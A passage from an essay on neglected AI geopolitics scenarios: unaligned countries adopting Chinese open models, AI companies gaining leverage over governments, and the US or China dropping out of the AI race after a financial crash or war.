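This future is more neglected than implausible. *Europe 2031* contains nearly all of its elements, but in that story Japan and South Korea decline to help the Dutch. A writer could have them agree instead and explore what follows. An early sign would be members of Pax Silica, the American-led group on chip supplies, meeting without the Americans, or a contract for chipmaking equipment that mentions access to AI models.

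### Unaligned countries on Chinese models

The second future could come about without a dramatic decision. In The Indian Express' *Best of Both Sides*, a commentator describes Washington as rationing India's access to AI models while Beijing courts the country. After the June order, American officials told allies that the best models would be for "trusted partners". Chinese models were cheaper, and anyone could download them. Zenobia Chan, in *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy*, explains that governments and companies in the region care less about having the best model than about price, how well a model handles local languages, and whether a foreign government can cut off their access to it.

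Suppose Indonesia's tax office adopts a Chinese open model in 2027 because it is cheap and runs on the office's own computers. Local companies adapt it to Indonesian, and universities teach students to use it. Vietnam, Brazil and Kenya do the same for similar reasons. By 2030 forty governments depend on the same family of models, and engineers in Jakarta and São Paulo maintain a shared version without China's help. These countries still buy American weapons or sell to American customers, and none of them has joined a Chinese bloc.

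China gains influence over technical standards but can't switch anything off. The United States loses customers and some of the money for its next models. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes America's window for shaping how AI spreads as narrow and probably shrinking.

This scenario depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models. They compete on price and openness partly because American controls have left them short of chips. If they caught up, they might stop publishing. The forty governments could keep using the models they had, but a model six and a half months behind the frontier today would be eighteen and a half months behind a year later if nobody improved it. With capability doubling every four months, the frontier would go from being about 3 times as capable as that model to about 25 times.

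The users might also worry about censorship, hidden weaknesses and political influence. The United States could make it harder to stay unaligned, for instance by refusing chips to data centres that run Chinese models. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* notes that neither superpower has clearly said what winning would mean, so it's hard to predict how much neutrality either will tolerate.

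This future requires the least change from the present of the four, which may be why nobody has written it. It has no crisis and no obvious hero. The clearest early sign of it would be several governments jointly paying to maintain their own version of a Chinese model. It would look less likely if a leading Chinese developer kept its best model private.

### Companies that governments need

In 2022, Ukrainian sea drones packed with explosives lost their connection on the way to Russian warships in Crimea. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite network, had decided not to activate the service there. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) uses the case to show that a private citizen abroad can decide the outcome of a state's military operation.

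A company with a much better AI than anyone else could do this on a larger scale. Imagine that in 2029 an American developer automates its research and stops selling its newest system. Instead, it offers to defend governments' computer networks on its own terms. Countries that refuse suffer more attacks, while those that accept let the company see their secrets and soon have no staff who understand their own defences. When two clients go to war, the company decides which to keep protecting. The American government also needs the system, and only the company's employees know what it can do. The Council on Foreign Relations observes that the companies that build AI models already hold most of the knowledge about the models' strengths and weaknesses.

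Whether a company could gain such power depends on the market. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, describes four possible markets, according to how expensive it is to build a good model and whether buyers can easily replace one model with another:

- Generic AI is cheap to build and easy to replace, like a medicine whose patent has expired.
- Brent Crude AI is easy to replace but so expensive to build that only giant companies can do it.
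- Specialized Frontiers have many niches, and different companies lead in different ones.
- Big AI is expensive to build and hard to replace.

Only Big AI gives a few companies this kind of hold over governments in general. A company selling Brent Crude AI might be enormously rich, but a government that disliked its terms could buy from a competitor.

The companies' own governments are another obstacle. In 2026 the satellite company Planet Labs agreed to a White House request to withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone. Anthropic obeyed the June order even though it meant suspending its best models altogether. A state can arrest a company's executives and seize its data centres, and the company needs both. The US government would probably win a direct confrontation with a company unless the company's AI were already powerful enough to resist force.

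So the strong version, in which companies replace states, is implausible for most of the story. A weaker version, in which they have decisive power over every government except their own, has already happened on a small scale and deserves more attention. *Silicon Blackmail*, one of the endings by the Centre for Future Generations, covers part of it, but its companies mainly want looser rules. The strong version would begin to look possible only if a developer openly refused a lawful order from Washington and the government gave way.

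### One of the two powers drops out

Nearly every scenario with two powers keeps both in place until near the end, though either could have a financial crisis, a political collapse or a disastrous war. A Foreign Affairs essay, summarised in the Bulgarian article *Войната за AI могъщество* ("The War for AI Power"), suggests that the outcome may be decided by which country can pay for a long contest without exhausting itself.

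The United States looks more exposed to a financial crisis than China because private investors pay for most of its AI. In this version, AI revenue disappoints in 2029 and lenders stop financing data centres. Developers cancel chip orders, then training runs. A divided Congress refuses to rescue them. Chinese developers also lose investors, but the state keeps the best of them going. By 2032 the strongest model is Chinese and anyone can download it. Bankrupt American companies sell data centres cheaply to Gulf funds, Indian conglomerates and European governments, and some of these buyers start to train their own models.

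In Aartsma and colleagues' Jungle future, the crash spreads to China, which loses one of its main markets and much of the value of its American bonds, so both powers turn inward. A crisis that spreads this way seems at least as likely as one confined to the United States. If neither power could pay for frontier AI, progress would slow everywhere, and a group of countries with $125 billion a year to spend would look like a serious contender.

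A crash doesn't destroy chips or knowledge, though. American companies still led the internet industry after the stock market collapse of 2000. The United States also has about seven times as much compute as China. If American companies bought no chips for two years while China doubled its compute each year, China would still have only a little over half the American total. And a government that talks of a race with China would be under great pressure to pay for the data centres itself. The United States would drop out of the race only if the crisis lasted much longer than two years or left the government unable to act.

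War could instead remove China from the race. In Capital's Punishment, China's attack on Taiwan leads to a long war at sea, but each power keeps its own economic bloc. A blockade that cut off Chinese industry's imports might halt China's AI programme for years, though American developers would also lose their main source of new chips. In the Council's survey, 53 percent of respondents expected a US–China conflict to concentrate AI capabilities further. They may be right about the first years, but if the war ruined Taiwan's chip factories, Japan or South Korea might be best placed to rebuild the industry.

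One power could plausibly lose a decade of progress, though a sudden and complete exit is implausible. Hardly anyone has worked out how other countries would use that decade. The first signs would probably appear in bond markets, where lenders would demand much higher interest from data centre companies. Developers would begin to resell chips they had ordered, while the Chinese government's spending on AI stayed the same.
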